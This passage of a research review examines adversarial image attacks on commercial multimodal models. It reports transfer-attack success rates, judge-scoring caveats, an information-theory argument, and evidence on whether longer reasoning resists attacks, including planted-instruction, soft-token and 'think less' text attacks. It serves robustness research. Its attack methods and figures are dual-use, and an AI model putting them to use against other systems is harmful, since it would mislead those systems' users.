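The attacks' success also depended heavily on the perturbation budget. M-Attack's success rate on GPT-4o fell from 95% at 16/255 to 82% at 8/255 and 26% at 4/255. At the same three budgets, it fell from 78% to 46% and then 11% on Gemini 2.0, and from 29% to 5% and then 1% on Claude 3.5. Researchers who train robust ImageNet classifiers usually work at 4/255, so the headline figures for commercial models come from a much more permissive setting. At 16/255, a person looking closely may well notice a faint texture, but it would rarely change what they think the picture shows.

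### Newer models under the same attack

Attacks have improved every year, so the gap between the best results of 2023 and 2026 mostly reflects stronger attacks. Comparing models under the same attack is fairer. Jia and colleagues' results allow this, because they ran two earlier attacks alongside their own on the same 1,000 pairs of pictures. The earlier attacks were M-Attack-v2, the 2026 successor to M-Attack, and MPCAttack, by Li, Xu and colleagues.

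| Model | M-Attack-v2 | MPCAttack | Jia and colleagues' attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 38.3% | 39.0% | 67.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.4% | 45.3% | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 32.3% | 31.5% | 61.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 72.3% | 72.4% | 82.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.9% | 68.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 52.5% | 67.3% | 77.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 55.3% | 71.3% | 81.2% |

With 1,000 pairs, a gap of less than about four points between two models could easily be chance. The GPT models became easier to fool and then harder, and GPT-5.6-Sol was the most resistant model in the table. Claude Opus 5 did a little better than its predecessor. Gemini 3.7 Flash did slightly worse than Gemini 3.5 Flash under all three attacks, but each difference is small enough to be chance.

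Jia and colleagues' attack succeeded an average of 75.0% of the time on six older commercial models and 66.7% on the five they tested in August. The drop may reflect the mix of models rather than progress, because three of the five August models belong to the GPT-5.6 family, and the attack succeeded less often on GPT models than on the others in both rounds.

The changes are larger over several model generations, with GPT becoming much harder to fool with MPCAttack and Claude much easier. In March 2026, Li, Xu and colleagues reported that the attack succeeded on 88.0% of pictures with GPT-5, 78.9% with Gemini 2.0 and 8.2% with Claude 3.5. Two months later, Wang, Ma and colleagues ran it on newer models and got 38.3% with GPT-5.4, 62.5% with Gemini 3.1 and 67.1% with Claude 4.6.

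Comparing models across studies is riskier than comparing them within one, but these gaps look too big to come from the choice of pictures. The study by Wang, Ma and colleagues and the one by Jia and colleagues agree well where they overlap. The success rate of M-Attack-v2 on GPT-5.4 was 36.9% in one and 38.3% in the other. The studies aren't fully independent, since Xiaojun Jia worked on both.

A transfer attack can't show whether OpenAI has made its encoder more robust or Anthropic has made its own less so. The success rate can fall because a company adopted an encoder that resists perturbations, or because it adopted one that is less like CLIP. Telling these explanations apart would require an attack computed on the commercial encoder itself, and the companies publish little about their encoders.

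The table suggests that some of the apparent resistance only reflects a poor match between the attack and the model. Two good attacks from early 2026 succeeded on GPT-5.6-Sol less than a third of the time. Jia and colleagues' attack nearly doubled that rate on the unchanged model, with the same budget and the same five open networks. They had tuned its settings on the six older models, so it wasn't designed around GPT-5.6. A transfer attack's success rate is therefore best read as a minimum, since another attack may do better.

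None of these models comes close to resisting the attack, though all are far more capable than Bard was in 2023. The August tests don't cover models released since then.

### What the success rate measures

To calculate these percentages, Jia and colleagues show the commercial model the altered photograph with the instruction "Describe this image, no longer than 25 words". They then ask the same model to describe the target picture. GPT-4o scores the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and a score of at least 0.5 counts as a success.

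The judge rarely matches two descriptions by accident, since one older attack in the comparison, Chain of Attack, averaged 0.1% on the six commercial models. But a score of 0.5 is a loose match. The judge's instructions define 0.5 to 0.7 as the same subject with missing details or a different perspective. The judge is also instructed not to penalise extra information, so a description that mentions both the real subject and the false one might pass.

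Wang, Ma and colleagues used the same instructions for their judge and reported how the success of their attack changes with the threshold:

| Required similarity | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 | Claude 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60.8% | 70.2% | 76.5% |
| 0.6 | 40.8% | 50.5% | 60.0% |
| 0.7 | 31.8% | 41.3% | 49.6% |
| 0.8 | 17.7% | 25.5% | 30.7% |

The right threshold depends on the attacker's purpose. A threshold of 0.5 is reasonable if the attacker wants a model to report a dog where there is a panda. An attacker who needs the model to describe a particular scene in detail succeeds much less often.

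The model under attack also writes the descriptions of the targets, which makes a match easier. Li, Xu and colleagues tested MPCAttack on Flickr30K, a collection of photographs, using its human-written captions as the reference. The attack succeeded an average of 19.1% of the time on four commercial models, compared with 63.4% on their main set of pictures, where the models had described the targets.

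They suggest that the human captions are partly to blame, because people describe the same photograph differently. Their data support this only in part. On Flickr30K, GPT-5's descriptions of pictures altered with the nearly harmless Chain of Attack failed to match the human captions of those pictures 16% of the time. The captions probably introduce about that much error, which is too little to account for the fall from 88.0% to 24.8% on GPT-5. The Flickr30K pictures also differ from the main set, so it isn't clear how much of the fall comes from the reference captions and how much from harder pictures. The 60% to 80% success rates may not carry over to other photographs and other ways of scoring.

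Other features of the test make the models look better than they are. A model can avoid describing the attacker's target image and still misdescribe the real one. Li, Xu and colleagues therefore also counted how often the description stopped matching the original photograph. MPCAttack caused this on 99.2% of pictures with GPT-5 and 66.7% with Claude 3.5, although it steered Claude 3.5 to the target on only 8.2%. Some of the Claude figure is noise, because Chain of Attack scored 36.1% on the same measure, but Claude 3.5 still often misdescribed the original without describing the target.

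Small samples can also mislead. Jia and colleagues ran their side experiments on 100 pairs, where their attack averaged 85.5% on the six older commercial models, compared with 75.0% on the full 1,000. M-Attack-v2 and MPCAttack also scored about ten points higher on the 100 pairs, so the gap arose because those pairs were easier, not because of tuning. This is a reason to distrust differences of a few points in any study that uses 100 pictures.

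All the source photographs were only 224 by 224 pixels, the size that the CLIP encoders take as input. A 12-megapixel phone photograph has about 240 times as many pixels. It's unclear whether the attack would work better or worse on larger images. They contain more real detail for a model to use, and shrinking them to fit the encoder may blur the perturbation, but they also give the attacker more values to change. Jia and colleagues found that their attack still works after common filters such as JPEG compression, although less often.

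The 25-word limit matters more for the question of reasoning. A model limited to one sentence will normally name the main subject and stop, without room to mention that the fur looks wrong or that the picture seems to contain two animals. Jia and colleagues didn't ask the models whether anything about the picture was suspicious, or give them a task in which a misreading would lead to a contradiction. Captioning also needs little deliberation, and they don't state whether the models' reasoning modes were on. Their results show that current commercial models misread these images when asked for a quick description, but not what the same models would conclude after thinking about them for several minutes.

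## The view that reasoning cannot repair a misread image

In *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash on the same altered pictures with thinking mode off and on. The attack worked about as often either way. They argue that the damage happens before reasoning starts, so "additional reasoning computation cannot recover from corrupted visual evidence".

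### The argument step by step

A language model receives only the vision encoder's vectors, not the image's pixels. *VEAttack* (2025) describes a design in which a single matrix multiplication connects the encoder's last layer to the language model.

The user's question doesn't change how the model processes the picture. The computation at each position in the input can draw only on earlier positions, and the image normally comes before the question. *Encoded but Unused* (2026) points out that whatever the model computes at the image positions therefore depends on the image alone. The reasoning comes after the question, so it doesn't change those computations either.

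An attacker alters the picture so that these vectors move close to those of a different picture. If the model has no other information about what the picture shows, it reasons from false evidence and may reach a wrong answer even if its reasoning is sound, as a doctor might when given another patient's X-ray.

Information theory has a theorem about such situations, the data processing inequality. Let Y be the true content of the picture, Z the encoder's output and R everything the model writes, including its answer. If R depends on Y only through Z, then

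I(Y;R) ≤ I(Y;Z).

I(Y;Z) is the mutual information between Y and Z, the amount by which knowing Z reduces uncertainty about Y, measured in bits. In words, reasoning can keep the information that the encoder's output holds about the picture, lose some of it or put it into a more useful form, but it can't add any. Picking tokens at random doesn't help, because random choices carry no information about the picture.

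The proof takes one line. There are two ways to split up the information that Z and R together hold about Y:

I(Y;Z) + I(Y;R | Z) = I(Y;R) + I(Y;Z | R)

The second term on the left is the information R adds about Y once Z is known. It is zero because R depends on the picture only through Z. The last term on the right can't be negative, so I(Y;R) can't exceed I(Y;Z).

Suppose a picture is equally likely to show a panda or a dog, so Y holds one bit. If an attack makes panda pictures produce exactly the same vectors as dog pictures, I(Y;Z) is zero and reasoning can do no better than chance. But if the best possible test on the attacked vectors could still identify the animal 90% of the time, Z holds at least 0.53 bits of information about Y. The inequality then allows reasoning to be right 90% of the time, even if the model's first answer is always "dog".

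The inequality limits what reasoning can recover, but that limit may be high. A model's wrong first answer is poor evidence of how much information about the correct answer remains in Z, the encoder's output. To conclude that reasoning can't help, one also has to show that the attack removes this information from Z and that the model has no other source for it.

### Thinking off and thinking on

Yuan and colleagues altered 1,000 photographs with a perturbation limit of 16/255, steering each towards a randomly chosen target picture. They computed the changes on three versions of CLIP over 300 steps. Their attack focuses on the parts of the encoder's output that differ most between neighbouring patches, because these parts carry fine detail. It also filters out the rapidly varying part of the gradient, which tends to be specific to the CLIP models and useless against others.

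Yuan and colleagues gave each commercial model the instruction "Describe this image." for both the altered picture and the target. GPT-4o then compared the two descriptions, as in Jia and colleagues' tests, and a similarity score above 0.5 counted as a success. Yuan and colleagues also reported results at three other thresholds. In each cell below, the first figure is with thinking off and the second is with thinking on.

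| Required similarity | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 75.4% / 72.9% | 94.2% / 92.7% | 84.4% / 79.7% |
| 0.5 | 44.5% / 46.1% | 76.8% / 74.0% | 50.8% / 51.0% |
| 0.7 | 26.8% / 28.9% | 58.5% / 59.9% | 32.5% / 34.8% |
| 0.9 | 3.8% / 3.3% | 12.1% / 15.0% | 4.0% / 4.6% |

At the standard threshold of 0.5, thinking raised the attack's success rate by 1.6 points on GPT-5.4, lowered it by 2.8 on Claude and raised it by 0.2 on Gemini. All three differences are within sampling error, since their 95% margins are about 4.4 points either way for GPT-5.4 and Gemini and 3.8 for Claude. Each margin combines the standard errors of the two success rates being compared, where a rate p measured on n pictures has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n).

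Averaged over the three models, thinking lowered success by 0.3 points, with a margin of error of about 2.4 points. The real margin is probably smaller, because this calculation treats the two runs as separate samples even though they used the same pictures. Thinking could still make a difference of a point or two, but these results rule out a large benefit in this test.

The results differ slightly at the loosest threshold, 0.3, where thinking lowered the success rate on all three models. The drop of 4.7 points on Gemini is larger than its margin of 3.4. Yuan and colleagues also ran three older attacks on the same 1,000 pairs. Across the four attacks and three models, thinking lowered success at 0.3 in all twelve comparisons, by about three points on average. Thinking had no such consistent effect at 0.5, and at 0.7 it raised success more often than it lowered it.

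Thinking therefore seems to remove a few weak resemblances to the target but not close ones. This could be a small amount of real correction, or it could be a change in style, if models write more specific descriptions after thinking. The score compares the description only with the target, so it can't show whether the model recognised the real subject in these cases.

At the strictest threshold, 0.9, with thinking on, the attack succeeded on only 3.3% of pictures with GPT-5.4, 15.0% with Claude and 4.6% with Gemini. The attack usually changes what the model identifies as the main subject without making it describe the target in full. The low figures are weak evidence that the real picture still influences the description, because two descriptions of a single unaltered picture would often score below 0.9 too.

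The biggest weakness of the comparison is its instruction, "Describe this image," which gives the model no reason to check its first reading of the image and no second fact to check it against. If the image vectors indicate a dog, the model has little to reason about and may stop almost at once. Yuan and colleagues leave visual question answering and multi-turn reasoning to later work. Their comparison also has only two settings, whereas the o1 image results, which look more favorable to reasoning, come from increasing the amount of reasoning in stages.

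### How much of the real picture survives in the encoder's output

The best evidence that an attack can replace one picture's internal representation with another's is ten years old. Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, took a source picture and a target picture and searched for a small change to the source that would make a network represent it like the target. They minimised

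‖φ(I) − φ(I_target)‖²  subject to  ‖I − I_source‖∞ < 10/255,

where φ(I) is the vector that a chosen layer of the network computes for image I. Earlier attackers had optimised for a wrong label. Labels don't appear anywhere in this formula.

A test of this method used 100 random pairs of pictures and a late layer of Caffenet, an image classifier. The layer outputs a vector of 4,096 numbers for each picture. Caffenet never gave the altered picture its original label, and it gave it the target's label 95% of the time. On average, the alteration reduced the distance between the picture's vector and the target's to 12% of what it had been. In 71% of cases, the altered picture and the target had the same three nearest neighbours among the vectors of other pictures in the target's class.

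Sabour and colleagues also found that the altered pictures' vectors fitted in well among those of natural pictures close to the target. Attacks that only aim for a wrong label produced vectors that fitted poorly among those of the nearest natural pictures, so they left a trace that a more careful attacker can avoid.

This strongly supports the claim that an encoder's output for one image can resemble its output for a different one, but it doesn't show that the original content is lost. The remaining 12% of the distance may be meaningless or may still identify the original image, and measuring the distance isn't enough to determine which.

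The vectors in a multimodal model can also retain more of the original content. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model, turns a picture of 448 by 448 pixels, which has 602,112 pixel values, into 256 vectors of 3,584 numbers each, or 917,504 numbers. A count of numbers is a crude measure of information, but nothing in this design forces the encoder to discard the original content.

How far the vectors move also depends on the budget. In a smaller test on 100 pairs, Yuan and colleagues' attack succeeded 4% of the time at 4/255, 28% at 8/255, 60% at 16/255 and 80% at 32/255, averaged over the three commercial models. At 4/255, the encoder's output usually does not resemble the target's, contrary to the premise.

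The original content survives partway through the encoder. When Sabour and colleagues reconstructed pictures from different layers of the attacked network, the reconstructions from early layers looked more like the source and those from later layers more like the target. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, measured this in a large image classifier. They trained a probe on each layer to read the picture's category from that layer's output. When they attacked the full network with a budget of 8/255, the probes' accuracy fell slightly in most layers and collapsed only near the end. In the middle layers, a picture of a dog altered to look like a car to the network was still represented mostly as a dog.

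This doesn't help a language model that receives only the last layer's output. An attacker can also choose which layer to disrupt. When Fort and Lakshminarayanan attacked the probe on a particular layer, its accuracy fell to zero, while distant layers were much less affected. An attack on a vision encoder normally targets the layer whose output the language model receives.

The layer may still hold information about the image, even though the probe's accuracy was zero. The pictures came from ten categories, so random guessing would be right 10% of the time. The attack had fooled that one probe, and a different probe on the same layer might have done better. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) notes a related argument from the debate over probes, that a probe that is too weak underestimates how much information a layer holds.

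Several other findings suggest that some of the original content reaches the end of the network:

- *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers* (2025) compared the internal vectors of attacked and clean pictures in vision transformers. The difference was small in the first layers and grew with depth. It stayed smaller on the residual connections, which carry each layer's input past the layer unchanged, so these may preserve part of the original.
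- *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (2021) reconstructed pictures from a classifier's output and got faithful results even for pictures the classifier had labelled wrongly. Those were ordinary mistakes, with no attacker involved, but they show that a wrong answer and a nearly intact representation can go together.
- *Line of Sight* (2025) attacked a vision-language model and found that the change involved hundreds of internal features. The features that changed most seemed random, with no clear link to the answer the attacker wanted. So this attack did not simply swap one picture's features for another's.

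The attack in *Line of Sight* also worked poorly with prompts other than the one it was optimised for, so a reasoning model might escape an attack like this by generating a different question about the picture. But an attack that targets only the encoder, like the one by Zini and colleagues, doesn't involve a prompt, so there is less reason to expect a new question to defeat it.

Signs of tampering can also survive in a network's final layers. *Neural Fingerprints for Adversarial Attack Detection* (2024) detected attacks from small random selections of activations in those layers. A model that could use such signs might at least flag the image as suspect, which is safer than a confident wrong answer but doesn't identify the panda. The paper acknowledges that an attacker who knows about the detector can optimise against it.

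### What the language model does with the altered vectors

In *Corrupted but Correct*, Arokiaraj, Huang and colleagues (2026) traced an attack from the encoder into the language model. They had full access to Qwen2.5-VL-7B and altered 200 photographs unrelated to coconuts, within a budget of 16/255, to make the model write "A coconut." The word "coconut" appeared in the model's descriptions of 38 of them.

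The team then used the logit lens, which converts the vectors inside the model into a ranking of all 152,064 tokens in its vocabulary. At the point where the image vectors enter the language model, the attack had moved "coconut" up the ranking by an average of 5,724 places for the 38 pictures where it worked, and by 3,619 places for the pictures they classed as resistant.

The two groups diverged deeper in the language model. At the last of its 28 layers, "coconut" still ranked 3,754 places higher in the first group than it had for the unaltered pictures. In a sample of 50 resistant pictures, it ranked 1,580 places lower than before the attack, with the reversal occurring around layers 15 to 18. Arokiaraj and colleagues conclude that resistance to attack depends substantially on the language model, whose bias toward likely descriptions can override the encoder's output.

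If that is right, the upstream argument is too simple, because similar damage to the encoder's output can lead to different answers. But the evidence is thin, because it comes from one model and one target phrase and, as the team points out, is correlational. The team also sorted the pictures partly by how well the attack on the encoder had worked, and it had worked poorly on the resistant ones. The encoder's output may therefore have differed between the groups in ways that the rank of a single word doesn't capture.

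The attack was also quite weak. Even in the pictures where it worked, it raised "coconut" only from around 14,400th place to around 8,700th at the language model's input, which is not a close imitation of a coconut. A stronger attack on the encoder might leave the language model less usable information. The result also covers only the computation for a single token. It shows that a language model can sometimes override a disturbed encoder, but not that it does so more often when it writes a long chain of thought.

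Arokiaraj and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the image vectors that enter the language model. It was fairly good at distinguishing vulnerable images from resistant ones, although the team warns that its definition of the two groups may have inflated this result. The probe predicted whether the attack would work, not what the image really showed. To find the limit on how much reasoning can help, researchers would need to train a powerful decoder to identify the true subject from the vectors of attacked images and test it on new attacks.

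Even if such a decoder, specially trained for the task, could recover the true content from Z, a language model might not be able to, however long it reasoned. Language models learn to interpret image vectors from ordinary pictures, in which vectors typical of a dog nearly always come from a dog. This training doesn't teach them to recognize a panda from the vectors of an attacked image.

### Information that doesn't come from the encoder

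The inequality assumes that the encoder's output is the model's only source of information about the picture, but the model often has others, such as the user's question, a file name, the text of the surrounding web page or earlier pictures from the same camera. If C stands for all this context, the limit becomes I(Y;R) ≤ I(Y;Z,C), where I(Y;Z,C) can be much higher than I(Y;Z).

Suppose a camera in a panda enclosure photographs pandas 1,000 times as often as dogs, and an attacker alters one panda picture in 100 so that the encoder's vectors for it are indistinguishable from those for a dog. There are then ten altered pandas for every real dog. A model given these figures should answer "panda" whenever it receives dog-like vectors from this camera, and it will be right ten times out of eleven. Reasoning about the context usually gives the right answer here, even though the attack has removed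 every trace of the panda from the encoder's output.

A model that reasons this way will also wrongly report a panda whenever a real dog gets into the enclosure. The reasoning works only if it includes the possibility that someone tampered with the picture. A model that treats its image vectors as reliable will report that a dog got in. In Yuan and colleagues' test, the source photographs came with only a three-word instruction, which offered no context to reason from.

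The model can also get new information from the pixels, in which case R no longer depends on Y only through Z. Yuan and colleagues' own results show how much a second encoding could matter. On 100 pairs, they blurred the altered pictures very slightly before giving them to the models. Attack success rates fell from 43% to 3% on GPT-5.4, from 82% to 29% on Claude Opus 4.6 and from 55% to 22% on Gemini 3 Flash. In the main test, turning on thinking had changed these rates by less than three percentage points.

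This follows from the upstream argument, since blurring changes the picture before it reaches the encoder and so produces a new Z. Blurring isn't a dependable defence, because an attacker who expects it can include it in the optimisation, as Athalye and colleagues did with other filters in 2018. Cutting off the edges of the picture and enlarging the rest left the attack at least as successful as before, so cropping and enlarging may not protect models that do this as part of their reasoning.

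The nearest test outside vision comes from the board game Go, where the program KataGo combines a neural network that judges positions with a search through possible future moves. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent that loses to amateurs but exploits a weakness in KataGo's network. It lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. The opponent won all 1,000 games against KataGo without search, and 97.3% when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than any human. The opponent won 82% of games when KataGo examined a million positions per move, and 72% at ten million, which takes over an hour per move on a good home computer. The last two figures come from 50 games each, so the true rate behind the 72% could easily be anywhere from about 58% to 84%. More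 search lowered the opponent's win rate very slowly, and KataGo typically estimated its own chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before it lost the ring. Training KataGo on such positions helped more but didn't solve the problem. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, trained new opponents that won 56% and 42% of games against two versions of KataGo that had received such training and examined 65,536 positions per move. Unlike reasoning about a fixed set of image vectors, KataGo's search works from the exact position on the board and the exact rules, so the data processing inequality doesn't limit it, and a deep enough search would eventually find the capture.

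## The view that longer reasoning corrects a misread image

The main reason to expect longer reasoning to help against adversarial images is that a model can use other evidence to correct an error by its vision encoder. If the encoder classifies a dog as a cat, the model might still use the fact that the animal is on a lead, that the user asked about a dog show, or that an earlier photograph from the same garden showed a terrier. Each clue is weak, but together they can lead the model to infer that the encoder's classification is probably wrong. The model can also consider that someone may have altered the picture. *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) describes the same intuition about robots, that reasoning before acting should compensate for a disturbed input, and calls it "largely untested".

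### What suspicion is worth

Suppose the context makes a dog nine times as likely as a cat. The encoder reads the picture as a cat, and on unaltered pictures its reading is right 95% of the time for either animal. If the model trusts the encoder, Bayes' rule gives

P(dog | "cat") = (0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95) = 0.045 / 0.140 ≈ 32%.

The model should answer "cat". Now suppose it allows a 20% chance that someone altered the picture, in which case the reading is no better than a coin toss. A dog then produces the reading "cat" with probability 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.14, and a cat produces it with probability 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.86. The result becomes

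P(dog | "cat") = (0.9 × 0.14) / (0.9 × 0.14 + 0.1 × 0.86) = 0.126 / 0.212 ≈ 59%.

The best answer is now "dog", although the picture and the context are the same as before. The answer changes once the model puts the chance of tampering above one in nine.

A weak clue can have the same effect. If a lead is three times as likely to appear with a dog as with a cat, seeing one raises the probability of a dog from 32% to 59%, even without any suspicion of tampering. This assumes that the attack has not also changed how the encoder reads the lead.

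As with the camera in the panda enclosure, suspicion makes a model less accurate when nobody is attacking. Here a trusting model is right about 95% of unaltered pictures, while the suspicious model answers "dog" every time and is right about 90%. Suspicion helps only if the model has a realistic estimate of how often people tamper with its pictures, and longer reasoning doesn't provide that estimate.

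Suspicion also changes little without context. If dogs and cats are equally likely to begin with, the same 20% suspicion only lowers the probability of a cat from 95% to 86%, and the model still answers "cat". This may partly explain why thinking mode made so little difference when Yuan and colleagues asked commercial models simply to describe a picture. The calculation takes only a few lines, so reasoning for thousands of tokens helps only if the model finds another clue or a reason to distrust the picture.

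### The evidence from text

The main evidence for this view comes from text tasks that Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI gave to o1-preview and o1-mini while varying how long the models reasoned. In the arithmetic tasks, the model had to solve a problem and ignore a marked passage that the attacker controlled. The attacker tried to make the model answer 42, the correct answer plus one, or the correct answer times seven. Adding more worked examples of the wrong behaviour to the passage made the attack stronger, but for any fixed number of examples, its success rate fell toward zero as the models reasoned longer. Longer reasoning also mostly stopped attacks that planted instructions in web pages. Forty human testers who tried to make o1-preview break its content rules needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level of reasoning and 22.6 at the highest. The main exception was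 requests for harmful advice, where an automated attacker could usually find a wording that the rules didn't clearly forbid, however long the model reasoned.

Other researchers have reproduced the text results. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, tested 12 open reasoning models with reasoning budgets from 100 to 16,000 tokens. QwQ-32B ignored planted instructions about 35% of the time at the smallest budget and about 75% at the largest. Wu and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to their prompts, which told the models not to follow such instructions. With more tokens, the models had more chances to recall and apply the rule. The gains hold only if attackers can't see the reasoning, and none of the tests used images.

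An example from the OpenAI paper shows why longer reasoning may help more with text than with images. After 22 planted examples with the answer 42, the model had to multiply 66 by 53. In its chain of thought, it considered answering 42, returned to the instruction to ignore the marked passage, and worked out 3,498. The attacker had added misleading text but left the real question and the instruction intact, so the model still had everything it needed to answer correctly. An adversarial perturbation has no marked passage to ignore, because it changes the picture itself, which is often the only evidence of what the picture shows.

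One of the text attacks comes closer to an adversarial image, though it still leaves the arithmetic problem intact. Zaremba and colleagues used gradient descent to compute "soft tokens", vectors that an attacker inserts directly into the language model's input, where an image's vectors also enter. They optimised these vectors to make the model write a sampled chain of thought followed by the wrong answer. With no limit on the vectors' size, a few succeeded nearly every time. When the team capped them at the average size of an ordinary word's vector, longer reasoning helped the model resist, but enough soft tokens still worked well at every level of reasoning tested.

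### The evidence from images

Zaremba and colleagues ran the image tests on o1-v, their name for a version of o1 that accepts pictures. The model had to name the object in each picture, and any wrong label counted as a success for the attacker. Two of the three picture sets were Attack-Bard, which contains 200 perturbed pictures, and the same pictures without the perturbations. The third, ImageNet-A, consists of ordinary photographs chosen because image classifiers get them wrong.

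The team published the results as charts, so the accuracies below are approximate. The Attack-Bard accuracies are based on McDonald and colleagues, who reported that the attack's success rate was 46% at first and 39% with the most reasoning shown.

| Pictures | Least reasoning | Most reasoning | Gain in points | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack-Bard, perturbed | 54% | 61% | 7 | 15% |
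| Attack-Bard, clean | 88% | 93% | 5 | 42% |
| ImageNet-A | 72% | 80% | 8 | 29% |

Longer reasoning improved accuracy on the perturbed images, and Zaremba and colleagues conclude that more compute makes the model more robust to adversarial images as well as adversarial text. But the attack still succeeded on nearly two in five images, whereas the success rate of many text attacks fell to almost zero.

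The seven-point gain is also doubtful evidence of resistance to the attack, because a model that had only become better at naming objects would produce much the same figures. Accuracy also rose by five points on the clean versions of the same pictures and by eight on ImageNet-A, which has no added perturbations. The perturbations lowered o1-v's accuracy by about 34 points with the least reasoning (88% minus 54%) and about 32 points with the most, a difference that could easily be chance on 200 pictures.

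Comparing gains in points slightly understates the improvement on clean pictures, since o1-v already got most of them right and had less room to improve. Longer reasoning removed about 42% of the errors on clean pictures but only about 15% of those on perturbed ones, which makes the case for resistance weaker.

Some real corrections may still be hidden in these averages. These would be pictures that o1-v always recognised when clean, misread under attack with little reasoning, and recognised under attack with more. A picture-by-picture count could separate them from ordinary mistakes that reasoning fixed with or without a perturbation, but the published averages can't.

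The researchers anticipated part of this criticism. They acknowledge that, because more compute makes a model more capable in general, critics could accuse them of "safetywashing", or presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety. They reply that their datasets aren't inherently tied to capability, and that robustness on similar datasets had even fallen as capability rose. They cite jailbreak benchmarks, on which models trained with more compute tended to be less robust. This is a fair defence of the text results, but it does little to defend the image results, because their charts show accuracy rising on clean images too.

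### Conditions that favoured the model

The attack was fairly easy to resist because the Attack-Bard images are older than o1. Zaremba and colleagues also didn't vary its strength, although they did so in most of the text tests. The stronger M-Attack fooled o1 on nearly every picture at the same perturbation budget, although by a loose measure of success. The 39% is therefore not an estimate of how well a model that reasons for longer would resist a determined attacker.

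The prompt also included the possible class labels. This context lets the model rule out answers. If a perturbation makes a bird look like something that isn't on the list, the model can reject its first interpretation and look for the closest label. A model that describes a street scene or operates a computer has no such list.

The image tests were also the only ones in which the researchers used special prompts to direct the model's reasoning towards robustness. McDonald and colleagues note that the wording of these prompts was not published. In the example of the dog and the cat, such a prompt might make the model think it more likely that someone had tampered with the picture. Even with these prompts and the most reasoning, o1-v misread 39% of the perturbed pictures. Without a comparison to tests that omit the prompts, it isn't possible to tell how much they contributed to o1-v's accuracy.

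Zaremba and colleagues were modest about how far their results go. They list four conditions for a model to respond safely under attack:

- It can separate its input into parts, such as instructions and data.
- A specification exists that sets out what is allowed and how to resolve conflicts.
- The model knows that specification.
- It can apply the specification to a particular case, including one unlike anything in its training.

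They present their results as evidence that longer reasoning helps only with the last of these. An adversarial image already causes problems at the first. A model may have a rule to disregard small perturbations, but the encoder combines the perturbation and the photograph into the same vectors. The model can't follow the rule unless it can tell which part of those vectors to disregard.

Even in text, more reasoning did not always help. The team compared the 5% of attempts on which a model reasoned longest with the median attempt at the same requested level. At every level but the lowest, the attack succeeded more often on average in the long attempts. They believe the model got stuck in unproductive loops, and they call a deliberate attempt to cause this "nerd sniping". Harder problems might also lead to both longer reasoning and more failures, so the comparison doesn't prove that the extra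 reasoning caused the failures. They also found a "think less" attack, a prompt that shortens the reasoning and makes models, especially o1-mini, easier to fool.

In OpenAI's January 2025 summary, the researchers call these findings "preliminary evidence" and suggest that longer reasoning could help against unforeseen attacks. That would be an advantage over adversarial training, which requires the trainer to decide in advance what kinds of changes an attacker may make. The paper lists stronger attacks on images as future work.

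### Newer models

McDonald and colleagues came closest to repeating OpenAI's image experiment. They ran Attack-Bard on several newer models, including one trained to reason at length, and found that the benefit of reasoning depended on how well the encoder already resisted perturbations. Yuan and colleagues tested much newer commercial models with thinking on and off, but only on captioning. Neither study repeated the OpenAI experiment on a current commercial model, increasing the reasoning in steps and including clean images for comparison.

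Research on unperturbed images helps show whether o1-v's gain could have come from a general improvement in accuracy. *VisRes Bench* (2025) tested models on visual puzzles with thinking mode on and off, and thinking raised accuracy for every model at all three levels of difficulty. Without thinking, open models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. GPT-5 did best overall, and its scores with high and low thinking differed only slightly. Gains on unperturbed images are therefore common, and most of the benefit may come from a small amount of reasoning.

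Some models do worse on certain tasks when they reason first. In *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), the average accuracy of 12 open-weight models fell from 29.2% to 20.2% on judging volumes and from 55.8% to 48.4% on a task about visible floors when they reasoned first. The images weren't adversarial, so the drop came from the reasoning itself or from how thinking mode changed the way the models answered. The effect of reasoning on clean accuracy therefore varies too much to generalize from one task to another.

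*The Perceptual Observatory Characterizing Robustness and Grounding in MLLMs* (2025) examined when reasoning corrects a mistake. On original pictures of celebrities, most successful corrections came in short chains of thought. On versions unlike the models' training data, corrections were rare and tended to come in longer chains. More often, the model stopped early with high confidence, without correcting the mistake. These results give the view some support, because a few corrections required longer reasoning. But a model that is confident in its first reading may not continue reasoning, and an adversarial image can produce that confidence.

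### What people do with more time

Another argument for the view is that people seem to need time to resist adversarial images. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) showed pictures to 38 people for about 63 to 71 milliseconds. Flickering random patterns followed immediately to interrupt further brain processing. Each person then had to choose between two categories, such as cat and dog.

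The team added a layer to ten image classifiers that blurs pictures roughly as the human eye does, then computed the perturbations on those classifiers. The perturbation budget was 32/255, large enough for people to notice. People made more mistakes on the adversarial pictures than on clean ones or on pictures with the same perturbation turned upside down, which adds just as much distortion but hardly affects classifiers. With cats and dogs, 22 of 35 people were less accurate on the adversarial version than on the upside-down one.

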